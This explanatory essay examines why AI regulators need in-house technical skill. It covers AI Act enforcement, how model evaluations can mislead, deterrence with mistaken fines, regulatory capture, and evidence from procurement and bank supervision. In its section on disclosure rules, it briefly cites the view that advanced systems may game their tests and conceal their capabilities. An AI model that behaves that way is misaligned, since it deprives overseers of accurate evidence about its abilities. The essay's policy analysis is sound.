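# Technical expertise inside government and the credibility of AI regulation

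## What does an AI regulator need technical skill for?

AI regulation is the law and official supervision that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Officials in Brussels and the member states began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The British and American governments run institutes that test the most advanced models. In all these places, companies know far more about their products than officials do, which economists call information asymmetry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) links gaps in government expertise to trouble writing sound rules and enforcing them from day to day.

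Regulation is credible when companies expect officials to detect and penalise breaches, and when others have reason to trust the officials' findings. People disagree about whether an agency can meet both conditions without its own technical staff, and the answer depends a good deal on what those staff would do.

### Capacity, powers, money and independence

Technical capacity means the people, tools, computing power and access that let an agency check technical claims about AI for itself. It is narrower than state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, but broader than in-house expertise, which covers only the skill of an agency's own employees. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to design AI institutions, divides an institution's capacity into a human part and an infrastructural part. For an agency that tests AI models, the infrastructure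 consists of test tools, computing power and access.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An agency's tools for running one are sets of tasks, software that feeds the tasks to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. It also needs computing power, because the largest models need specialised chips and a serious evaluation may run a model thousands of times. Access can be limited to typing in questions and reading the replies, or it can extend to the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) or a version without safeguards. Each part is of little use alone. An engineer without access can only read what the company has written, and an agency that has the weights but no chips cannot run the model.

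Technical skill is distinct from legal powers, money and political independence. A statute can entitle an agency to inspect source code that nobody on its staff can read. An agency with money can buy chips faster than it can build a staff of experienced testers. A minister can overrule a highly skilled agency, and a fully independent one may have no engineers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, scores an oversight body's mandate and independence separately from its "resources and expertise". Because that last criterion combines funding with skill, a generous budget could hide a lack of engineers. The AI Act is more specific. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires national authorities to act independently and, in a different paragraph, requires member states to give them money, infrastructure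 and enough permanently available staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies".

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the applications that companies build with AI. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and at least one notifying authority. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the notifying authority designates independent "notified bodies" to assess high-risk systems before they reach the market, rather than assessing the systems itself.

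Amendments in 2026 moved some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels. Under *Article 75* in the European Commission's amended text, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The first group has exceptions, including AI in products that EU safety law already covers and certain systems that police forces or banks provide. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get enough information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

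Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Office's powers over general-purpose models as a sequence. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then require changes to the model or even its withdrawal from the market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and has no power to compel companies. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026.

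### The work, task by task

**Setting rules and thresholds.** The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text requires the Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, so someone has to notice when that happens. The threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. Their statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few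 years.

The compute threshold can also miss capable models. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good technique applied after training can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even at fivefold, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, could perform like an unassisted model trained with 10²⁵. Officials who cannot follow such changes may supervise the wrong companies or write rules around tools that do not work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Watermarking became popular among policymakers while it was still unclear whether existing methods could achieve what they wanted.

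A regulator needs technical skill to read company documentation. A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model and its test results and argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. The reader needs to know enough about machine learning to see what the argument leaves out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on a distinction from the scholars Collins and Evans between interactional expertise, which lets a person talk competently with specialists, and contributory expertise, which lets a person do the specialists' work. According to the paper, AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which is starting to fall short for the most capable models. An agency with neither kind can confirm that it received a report but can do little to assess it.

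A regulator needs technical skill to decide what to request. *Article 91* in the European Commission's text requires the Commission to specify what information it wants from a company. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires more detail when the Commission demands access to a model. The decision must name the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and it may set minimum connection speeds. Access can extend to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the Commission can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. A lawyer can draft such an order, but it takes someone who has run similar tests to know whether the evaluators need the weights or just a fast connection to a version without safeguards. If the Commission requests the wrong thing, the company can comply in full and the Commission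 will still be unable to answer its question.

**Running or repeating evaluations.** *Article 92* in the European Commission's text lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance where the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Deciding whether the documents are insufficient is itself a technical judgment. The safety chapter's standards for companies' own testing teams indicate what an official team would need. They suggest qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also call for engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. An unskilled team can miss its own mistakes, because a badly run test can produce the same low score as a harmless model.

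**Investigating incidents.** When an AI system causes serious harm, an investigator has to read logs and try to reproduce the failure to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the way somebody used it. The investigator also has to act quickly because, according to the chapter, the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of a serious incident. Officials who do not know which records exist cannot ask the company to keep them, and may end up accepting its account of the cause.

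A regulator needs technical skill to defend its decisions. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside technical experts can read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, under confidentiality terms and with some exceptions, such as the Commission's internal papers. The company can later challenge the decision in court. At each stage, specialists will ask why the evaluators chose the tasks they used to test the model and whether anyone else would get the same score, and an agency that cannot answer may lose the case even if it was right about the model.

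### A model just below the line

Suppose a company reports that its new model solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks, below the company's danger threshold of 50. The Code requires thresholds of roughly this kind. For the main risks, including cyberattacks, companies must define measurable tiers of capability and apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. An official who receives the report has several things to check.

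One detail a regulator needs to check is which version of the model the testers ran. A developer may continue training a model after the test or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more capable. Matching the version names in two documents is easy, but it takes an engineer to judge whether the differences between versions could change the test score.

The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for instance with better prompts, outside software or repeated attempts, and UK AISI calls it "part science, part craft". Under the Code, testers should match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. The number of attempts alone can change the score. If a model solves a task one time in five, it has about a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.8⁵). Developers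 use this kind of scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the disclosures of eight companies, records five-attempt results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An official would want to know whether the 42 came from single attempts, because a real attacker can keep trying.

Safeguards can also depress the score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a poorly designed scoring system counts a refusal as a failure. Suppose 10 of the 58 failures were refusals. If the model would otherwise have solved those tasks at the same rate as the other 90, its true score is about 47. The Code therefore says that test teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. To find out whether failures were refusals, the official has to read transcripts,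 but a Model Report has to include only five random samples from each evaluation. With one transcript per task, five samples would miss all ten refusals 58 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but someone there has to recognise that five are too few.

Finally, the score is uncertain even if the testers ran the test well. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 32 to 52 and includes the threshold. Using 1,000 tasks would narrow the interval to about 39 to 45, but it would not correct for weak elicitation, which biases every result in the same direction.

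A lawyer working alone could check part of this list. They could confirm that the report arrived on time, identifies the version, describes the elicitation and scoring, and includes the samples and details of a safety margin. They could also confirm that it includes any available report from an outside evaluator, or a justification if there was none. And they could question the company directly, because a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. This works for a question like "Were the safeguards on?" but not for "Did you try hard enough?", because the company can sincerely say yes and be wrong.

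### Where the skill can come from

An agency has four possible sources of technical skill, including its own specialists and outside contractors. The European Commission, for example, may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Some of these experts may come from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities. When the Commission judges a contractor's independence, it must consider any contracts the contractor has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

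The third source is private, or third-party, auditors, which check a company's compliance and are separate from both the company and the regulator. Notified bodies are one example. When they assess a high-risk system for the AI Office, they act on the Commission's behalf, but the company pays them directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours a largely private auditing regime for the most advanced models, with governments overseeing it and setting baseline standards.

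Much of the evidence in a Model Report comes from the regulated developer's own tests. Before demanding access to a model, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about those tests and its internal safeguards.

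## Why would companies discount a regulator that lacks expertise?

A company facing a costly rule can compare the cost of complying with what it would expect to lose by disobeying. Economists have modelled crime in roughly this way since Gary Becker's work in 1968, and in 1986 Ivan Png added the authorities' mistakes to the model. Technical skill matters here mainly because it changes how often a regulator makes those mistakes.

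### Fines and mistakes

Let F be the fine, c the cost of complying, h the chance that the regulator fines a company that breaks the rule, and f the chance that it fines a company that obeys. A violator expects to lose hF. A company that complies expects to lose c + fF, because it pays for compliance and still runs some risk of a mistaken fine. Compliance is cheaper only if

(h − f)F > c.

Under the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros would face a maximum fine of 3 percent, or 300 million euros. If compliance costs 20 million euros, the regulator has to fine violators only slightly more often than compliant ones to make compliance worthwhile, because h − f must exceed just 20/300, or about 6.7 percentage points.

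The company may expect to pay less than the maximum, though, because an agency that is unsure of its evidence may settle for a smaller fine, and a court may reduce the fine on appeal. If the company expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, or 30 million euros, the gap must exceed 20/30, about 67 percent. Even an agency that never fined an innocent company would then have to fine more than two-thirds of violators.

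Expertise raises h, the chance that the agency catches a company in breach, and lowers f, the chance that it wrongly finds a compliant company in breach. Suppose an agency investigates half of all companies each year. A skilled team recognises 80 percent of the breaches it investigates and wrongly finds a breach at 10 percent of the compliant companies it investigates, so h is 40 percent, f is 5 percent and the gap between them is 35 points. An unskilled team recognises 40 percent of breaches and wrongly finds a breach at 30 percent of compliant companies, so the gap is 5 points. With a fine of 300 million euros, a company has reason to obey the skilled team and ignore the unskilled one. With a fine of 30 million euros, even the skilled team would have to investigate nearly every company to give them reason to obey.

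A larger fine can make up for a small gap between h and f. The unskilled team's 5-point gap would be enough if the fine were above 400 million euros. But at that level a compliant company would expect to lose 60 million a year to mistaken fines, three times what it spends on compliance, and it might prefer to leave the market. If the agency is guessing, h equals f and no fine is large enough.

*Strategic classification*, a branch of machine learning theory about people who game automated decisions, has produced a similar result. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an organisation that screens applicants and whose audits wrongly flag some honest ones. If it audits beyond a certain intensity, qualified applicants stop applying. An organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that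 harm audits more and punishes less.

The formula gives wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal the same weight. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another under varying risks of each error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. People in a laboratory are only a rough proxy for a company with a legal department, but the result does not support the idea that an agency can make up for poor tests by accusing companies more freely.

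Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, challenged the idea that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, but his objection concerns mistakes of identity. You risk being arrested for someone else's burglary whether or not you commit one yourself, so that risk does not affect your choice. The objection has little force here because an AI regulator usually knows which company made the model and is more likely to be wrong about whether a breach happened.

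A calculation for India's data protection law makes the regulator's task look easier. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. It complies if the chance of a breach that is punished exceeds 2.9 percent. The book concludes that the enforcement board's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. However, the calculation leaves out mistaken fines, and even a mediocre agency could meet such a low threshold as long as companies expected the full penalty. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a simulation of audits that check whether AI operators have removed people's data from their models, also found that beyond a certain point larger fines added less and less compliance.

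Technical experts can help an agency check companies' AI systems only where it has the legal right to inspect them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with systems that companies use only in-house: officials may need to know a system's computing power or capabilities to show that the law covers it, but they cannot demand that information until they have shown that it does. Hiring more engineers would not remove this legal obstacle.

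### What a company learns from silence

Companies do not know h and have to infer it from what the regulator does. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a company that cannot tell which of two types of inspector it faces. A functioning inspector can audit more often by trying harder, while a constrained one audits rarely whatever happens. After each period without an audit, the company thinks its inspector is more likely to be constrained.

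As an invented example, suppose the constrained inspector audits in 10 percent of periods and the functioning one, at full effort, in 40 percent. The company starts out thinking the two equally likely. After five periods with no audit, it believes there is about an 88 percent chance that the inspector is constrained and about a 13 percent chance of an audit in the next period, down from 25 percent at the start. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough silence leads the company to break the rule even when the inspector is functioning and working at full effort.

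An audit that finds nothing can interrupt this process, because it shows that the inspector can carry one out. If the company cares a lot about the future, the regulator may also have to be silent for a very long time before the process starts. And in the model the first detected violation ends the relationship, whereas an AI company can pay a fine and carry on. Still, the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so companies have little to judge it by except its first few evaluations, which may shape their expectations for some time.

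### Officials who cannot hit the target

So far we have assumed that the agency's staff try to enforce the law. In *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), the American political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty asked when officials would try. Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, explains how a closely related model works.

A legislature, a president and an official each prefer some point on a line, which might run from lax to strict enforcement. The legislature passes a law that permits a range of outcomes, and the president can veto it. The official then aims at a point, but the outcome lands a random distance away, up to a maximum error Ω that is small when capacity is high. If the outcome falls outside the legal range, the legislature catches the official with probability γ, and the official then receives a penalty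 δ. The politicians see the outcome but not the official's aim, so they may punish an official who tried to obey and missed.

Low capacity does damage in two ways. New programmes are worth less because officials carry them out badly, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. Inaccurate officials also have less reason to obey the law, which is the compliance effect. When an accurate official aims slightly further outside the legal range, the chance of getting caught rises sharply. For an inaccurate official it rises less, so there is less to gain from giving up a preferred policy in order to comply. When the expected penalty is modest, doubling an official's maximum error halves the furthest a law can move that official from the preferred policy. That distance also shrinks as the official's action becomes more likely to decide the outcome.

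Suppose a law requires officials to find out whether AI models are dangerous, but they cannot run a sound test. They will get some answers wrong however hard they try. It would be natural for them to drift towards work they can do, such as checking that documents arrived on time, and companies that noticed would put their effort into documents too. This argument goes beyond the model, which includes no regulated company and assumes that officials and politicians know equally well what each policy would do. It also depends on treating capacity as accuracy, but *Organizational Capacity and Project Delays* (2023) cites theorists who model capacity in other ways, such as the cost of controlling officials.

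The 2004 article concludes that politicians in places with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or institutions such as courts. The chapter's formula suggests one reason. When the maximum error, Ω, is large, neither a higher penalty nor a modest gain in accuracy increases compliance much. Cutting the maximum error from 10 to 9 extends the law's pull on officials by 11 percent, while cutting it from 2 to 1 doubles it. Reducing errors is also valuable in itself, so how strongly politicians are discouraged from reform depends on its cost. But a minister who pays for a handful of engineers may see little change before the next election in how closely officials follow the law.

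Some politicians may prefer a regulator that lacks expertise. In Sisak and Swank's model (*Trust and Policy Capacity*, 2026), politicians in a polarised society who are sceptical of a policy may deliberately appoint less capable officials, which leaves the state less able to design policies that work.

### Learning from the companies

McCarty's later chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* considers agencies that know less than the industry they oversee. It discusses the debate over financial reform after the 2007–08 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks and separate investment banking from ordinary lending. The Dodd-Frank Act largely took the other approach, which left the industry's structure alone and gave the agencies more capacity and power to monitor it. That approach depends heavily on the agencies' ability to understand what they are monitoring.

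*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a formal model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in self-regulation, because it fears that the agency will use what it has learned to impose a policy the firm dislikes.

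An AI company could reason the same way about a test for hacking ability. Once it has built a good one, the AI Office can ask for the results and base a stricter requirement on them, so the company may prefer a cheaper test that reveals less. An agency that depends on the company must either accept the company's preferences or learn less. The model's key premise is that the agency has no other way to learn. Officials who can run their own tests, or read good research from universities and government institutes, are in a better position than McCarty's regulator.

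A regulator that depends on companies for technical information can be swayed by them even if no one lies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical information, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, also applies the term to selective disclosure, where a company shares only some of its evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's point that the expertise firms offer to regulators is entangled with their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which prefers private governance to a central regulator, observes that officials find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise.

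The evidence for information capture is weaker than the theory. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* notes that large computational studies of public comments find at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has also warned that a rule matching an industry's preferences does not prove capture, since the industry may have been right. Von Knebel uses a distinction that Carpenter and David Moss drew in 2013 between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, under which regulation still helps but achieves much less than it could.

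### Reputation

Carpenter's 2001 history of the US Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior found, in Huber and McCarty's summary, that agencies with a reputation for competence had far more room to start new programmes without explicit approval from Congress. Such a reputation can also reduce the need for enforcement, because a company that expects an agency's findings to survive in court has a reason to fix a problem before the agency spends anything on a case.

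A regulator's reputation for expertise can rest on a few visible decisions. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rejected an application to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. A lawyer who only checked that the application was complete would have had no grounds to reject it.

Concern for reputation can also make officials timid. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* explains a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which a regulator wants to make the right decision but also to look competent to an evaluator, such as a politician, a future employer or the press. A firm that dislikes a decision can complain publicly and draw attention to possible mistakes, so the regulator may go easy on it to keep it quiet. Officials who do not trust their own test results have the most to fear from such a complaint.

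### Should the law come first?

Although this seems to suggest that governments should build technical capacity before they pass demanding laws, supporters of moving early don't think an agency's skill is fixed when enforcement begins. They expect the law to create work that attracts and trains experts. Gailmard and Patty (2004) model how this could happen in *Slackers and Zealots*. In their model, expertise takes effort to acquire and is most useful inside the agency, so officials invest in it only if they have secure jobs and real discretion over policy. An agency with no powers would struggle to give them that incentive. Waiting also has a drawback, because policy can matter most in the early stages of a technology, as Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*.

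The FDA, for example, gained new powers after disasters and learned to use them over time. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the agency only 60 days to reject it. After thalidomide, amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

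But the FDA's expertise and legal powers seem to have grown in alternating steps. In 1937 it already had inspectors and chemists, and it sent nearly all of them out to recover the medicine. Kelsey's decision on thalidomide also came before the 1962 amendments.

Huber and McCarty describe a case where government capacity may have grown before lawmaking did. The United States began to replace political patronage with a professional civil service in 1883. Each two-year Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code, the compilation of federal law, in the decade before the reform and about 340 in the decade after. The number eventually passed 1,300 as the reform spread to 80 percent of federal workers by 1920. Huber and McCarty warn against reading this as hard evidence of cause and effect, and many other things changed in those years.

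A law that far exceeds an agency's capacity to enforce it can also do lasting harm. ESID, a research centre on the politics of development, describes countries that adopt "best practice" laws which their agencies cannot enforce. Officials come under pressure to tolerate violations, this becomes normal, and firms that face tough laws and weak enforcement see little reason to lobby for a more capable agency. This is a direct objection to the law-first argument, because firms are one of the groups that might otherwise have pushed for capacity to catch up.

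Rich democracies do not automatically develop enough administrative capacity either. Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic quality and the gap between implementation burden and administrative capacities*, start from the observation that democratic governments produce more policies than they can implement. They find a smaller gap where the officials who write policy help carry it out, and where those who carry it out can easily pass their concerns back. For AI, this favours a law that starts with duties the agency can already check and adds harder ones as the agency hires, though legislators may find it difficult to revisit the law.

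### Rules that demand less skill

Governments could also choose rules that are easier to enforce. Under liability, officials don't have to judge a company's precautions in advance. If a company has to pay for whatever harm it causes, it can decide for itself which precautions are worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 million euros and lowers the chance of a 2-billion-euro accident by two percentage points. It saves the company 40 million in expected damages, so the company buys it without an inspector's involvement. If the company has only 500 million euros to lose, however, the expected saving falls to 10 million and the safeguard costs more than it saves. Liability therefore works worst for the largest harms. A court also has to decide whether the model caused the harm, so the technical question is postponed and moved to the court.

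Under disclosure rules, the agency doesn't have to do the checking itself. Companies publish their test results, and researchers, customers and journalists can look for problems. This works only if outsiders can understand the model from what is disclosed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that they may not be able to for the most advanced systems, particularly if a system can game its tests and conceal what it can do. Someone also has to catch false or incomplete disclosures, which brings back the problem of h and f.

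Simple bans and structural limits are meant to make breaches easy to recognise, so that enforcement takes less expertise. An inspector can see, for example, whether a shop is selling a banned product. *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber, 2012) argues for this approach in finance, and the economist Mark Calabria argued in ProMarket that industry has most influence when an issue is so complex that regulators need its help to understand it. But lawmakers would need as much expertise as ever to draft the rules, because a rule that is easy to enforce can still target the wrong thing, like a computing threshold that covers hundreds of harmless models and misses a dangerous one.

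Governments could also require companies to prove that they comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies when such a rule can exclude every non-compliant provider but no compliant ones, given that the regulator sees only a limited sample of a model's behaviour. The regulator still has to define what counts as a failure, and a poor definition could lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". The cost of proving compliance may also favour large, established companies.

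### Experts from the industry

Hiring AI specialists can make an agency more independent of the companies it would regulate, even though many specialists have worked for those companies and may bring their views with them. In *Going Into Government*, Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) model an interest group that offers to do high-quality technical work on a policy if the government moves the policy closer to the group's wishes. A government that cannot do the work itself has to accept poor terms. An insider who joins the government improves its ability to do the work, so the group loses some of its leverage, even if the insider still agrees with the group about policy.

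The result relies on the assumption that the insider cannot change what the government wants. Hübert and colleagues do not claim that this is true in practice, and cite earlier studies which found that regulators who came from industry favoured their former industries. An engineer who runs evaluations under someone else's direction fits this assumption better than one who decides which risks are acceptable.

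## Does official expertise change outcomes in other fields?

If the models in the previous section are right, companies should behave better when skilled officials watch them. This is hard to test because agencies don't assign work at random. The most capable offices often get the hardest jobs, so their results can look worse than those of weaker offices with easier jobs. Economists have found ways around this problem, mostly in studies of officials who buy things for the government or supervise banks. For aviation and road safety, the best evidence comes from official inquiries, which describe single cases in much more detail but don't show how typical those cases are.

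### Officials who buy

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction work from 2010 to 2015. The average contract was priced at $531,700 and planned to take 244 days, but it cost about $892,000 and took 486 days. The contracts came from 96 bureaus, which are subdivisions of federal agencies. The researchers measured each bureau's competence using an annual survey in which federal employees rated the overall quality of their unit's work on a five-point scale.

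Competence showed a small benefit when bureaus were compared within the same agency, on contracts of similar type, size and length, though contracts also differ in ways that no database records. The benefit was not visible in a simple comparison between agencies. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice had the lowest. But NASA averaged 0.75 on a cost score, compared with 0.86 for Veterans Affairs, probably because NASA buys more complicated things. The score is the agreed price divided by the final price, so 1 means no overrun.

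To find a change in a bureau's competence that didn't also change the difficulty of its contracts, the researchers therefore used employee deaths. When an employee dies unexpectedly, the bureau loses that person's knowledge and takes months to replace it. One measure was whether a white-collar employee aged 49 or under who earned at least $50,000 had died. The other was whether any of the bureau's white-collar staff had died in the state where the contract was carried out, in the year the bureau awarded it.

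A death of the second kind lowered the competence rating by 0.14 standard deviations and the cost score by 0.06. If deaths affect contracts only by making the bureau less competent, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of competence on the cost score, which is 0.47 with unrounded figures. Using both measures together, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more competence reduces delays by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent, and roughly halves the number of renegotiations. The effect on costs is about seven times the one they found without using deaths. Raising every bureau to the level of NASA's Glenn Research Center, at the 90th percentile, would save an estimated $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

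A lot depends on that assumption, and a death could delay a contract simply by leaving the office short of staff. The researchers answer that the survey question is broad enough to capture such disruption, but then "competence" includes having enough staff as well as skilled staff. Large bureaus are also more likely to lose somebody in any given year, and 91 percent of the contracts came from a bureau that had just lost at least one of its younger, better-paid employees. The main estimates control for how much a bureau buys but not for how many people it employs, so they may partly reflect differences between large and small bureaus. When the researchers compared each bureau only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to how little the ratings change in six years.

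The survey also asked more specific questions. Answers about whether colleagues cooperated to get the job done accounted for 83 percent of the variation in bureaus' overall ratings, far more than answers about whether the unit could recruit people with the right skills. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an AI regulator could hire excellent engineers and gain little if its lawyers don't work with them. Competence also mattered more in bureaus with complex contracts and where officials had more discretion. An AI regulator's work is closer to these cases than to routine purchasing. Repeating the study with newer data will be difficult because the US government announced in June 2026 that it was decentralising the survey, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency*.

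In the other large procurement study, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) judged Russian purchasing officials by the prices they paid rather than by self-ratings, using 16 million purchases made between 2011 and 2016. To account for the difficulty of the task, they excluded services and construction and kept only off-the-shelf goods, where the official's job is to get a given item as cheaply as the rules allow. They used software to sort the contract descriptions into narrow product categories so that they could compare prices for similar goods. They repeated the analysis for medicines, which they could match almost to the barcode, and most of their methods gave similar results.

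A high price might still be the fault of the hospital or school that wanted the goods. Russian officials change employers and often buy for several organisations, about five on average, and this made it possible to separate the two. The model treats the logarithm of the price as a sum:

log price = item and market conditions + official + organisation + chance.

If the prices a hospital pays fall when a new official takes over its purchasing, and the same official gets low prices for a school across town, the lower prices can be attributed to the official. The data contain 65,000 changes of official. Officials were ranked by the prices they had paid on behalf of other organisations. When an organisation switched from an official in the most expensive quarter to one in the cheapest, the prices it paid fell by 18 percent. The drop came at the switch, with no sign of improvement beforehand, and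 prices rose by a similar amount when an organisation switched the other way.

Best and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in prices to officials and their organisations. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations, about 0.49 to 1.28. As a share of variance, the more common measure, it is about 15 percent. Even so, bringing the worst quarter of officials and organisations up to the 75th percentile would save 12 to 14 percent of spending. Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, overruns and complaints.

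The better officials attracted more bidders and turned fewer of them away. One official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. An AI regulator that could not judge a company's safety argument might be similarly strict about its paperwork.

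The researchers cannot tell how much of the difference between officials comes from knowledge rather than effort, useful contacts or honesty. However, regional measures of corruption predicted very little, while experience and specialisation in a product were both associated with lower prices.

They also found that the effect of a rule depends on who carries it out. In some years Russia gave domestic manufacturers a 15 percent advantage in auctions for certain goods. This lowered prices by 12 percent where the least effective quarter of officials ran the auctions, because local firms now thought it worth bidding. The most effective quarter already had plenty of bidders and saved only 0.7 percent, and some of the best officials ended up paying more. A government that copies another country's AI law might likewise get a different result if its agency has very different staff.

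### Officials who supervise banks

Bank supervision is closer to AI regulation, because officials try to change what a company does. US supervisors meet a bank's managers, read its internal reports and judge whether it is controlling its risks. They can order changes and, if the bank doesn't comply, restrict its growth or fine it.

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so a naive comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. These date from 1913 and no longer match the geography of American banking, so a bank that ranks fourth by size in a district of small banks might rank only eleventh in another. Time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on the top five or so banks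 in each district as the banks' size, complexity and risk would predict.

The researchers then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The share of troubled loans was about half a percentage point lower at the top-ranked banks, or roughly a quarter less, and their earnings were about 60 percent as volatile. The gap appeared mainly in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues did not find lower profits or slower growth at the top-ranked banks, and they estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours goes with 9 to 10 percent less volatility in earnings.

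The difference in troubled loans is significant only at the 10 percent level, capital ratios hardly differed, and the analysis excludes the very largest banks because they had no match. More importantly for this section, hours measure supervisors' attention, not their expertise. Two supervisors could spend a week in the same bank and only one might notice that its risk model is wrong. The researchers say they did not observe the quality of supervision.

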